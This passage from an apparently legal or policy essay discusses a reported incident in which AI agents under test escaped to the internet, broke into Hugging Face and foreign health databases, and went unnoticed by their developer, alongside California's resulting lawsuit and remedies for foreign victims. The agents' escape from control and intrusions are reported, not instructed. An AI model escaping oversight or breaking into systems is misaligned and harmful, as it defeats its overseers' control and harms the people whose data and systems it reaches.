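That attack was close to the kind of near miss Weil describes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

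California sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

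A public lawsuit of this kind avoids many of the obstacles that foreign victims face. Nobody can plausibly argue that California's claim about a San Francisco company belongs in another country. The state doesn't have to show how much each victim lost, and it can ask for penalties even if the damage was small. If it wins a court order on safer testing, people everywhere will benefit, including those who could not have afforded a lawyer.

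Foreign victims would probably receive none of the civil penalties, which would go to public authorities in California. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, but the patients and the foreign governments would have to bring their own claims.

An attorney general also chooses cases on behalf of local people. Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the state's case as being about harm to Floridians. OpenAI could settle such cases by improving its age checks and crisis referrals in the United States, without doing the same in Kenya.

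California's investigation is also relevant to Ramakrishnan's concern about disclosure. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, the threat of liability may have made the company more secretive, though it did publish reports on the attack. A lawsuit gives the state stronger powers to demand the information it is missing, and any evidence that becomes public could help foreign victims too.

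A foreign government whose database the agents entered could sue in San Francisco, as British Columbia did. It could oppose a forum motion more easily than the province, because no local gunman or police force was involved between OpenAI's conduct and the damage. Most of the witnesses to how the agents escaped would be OpenAI staff.
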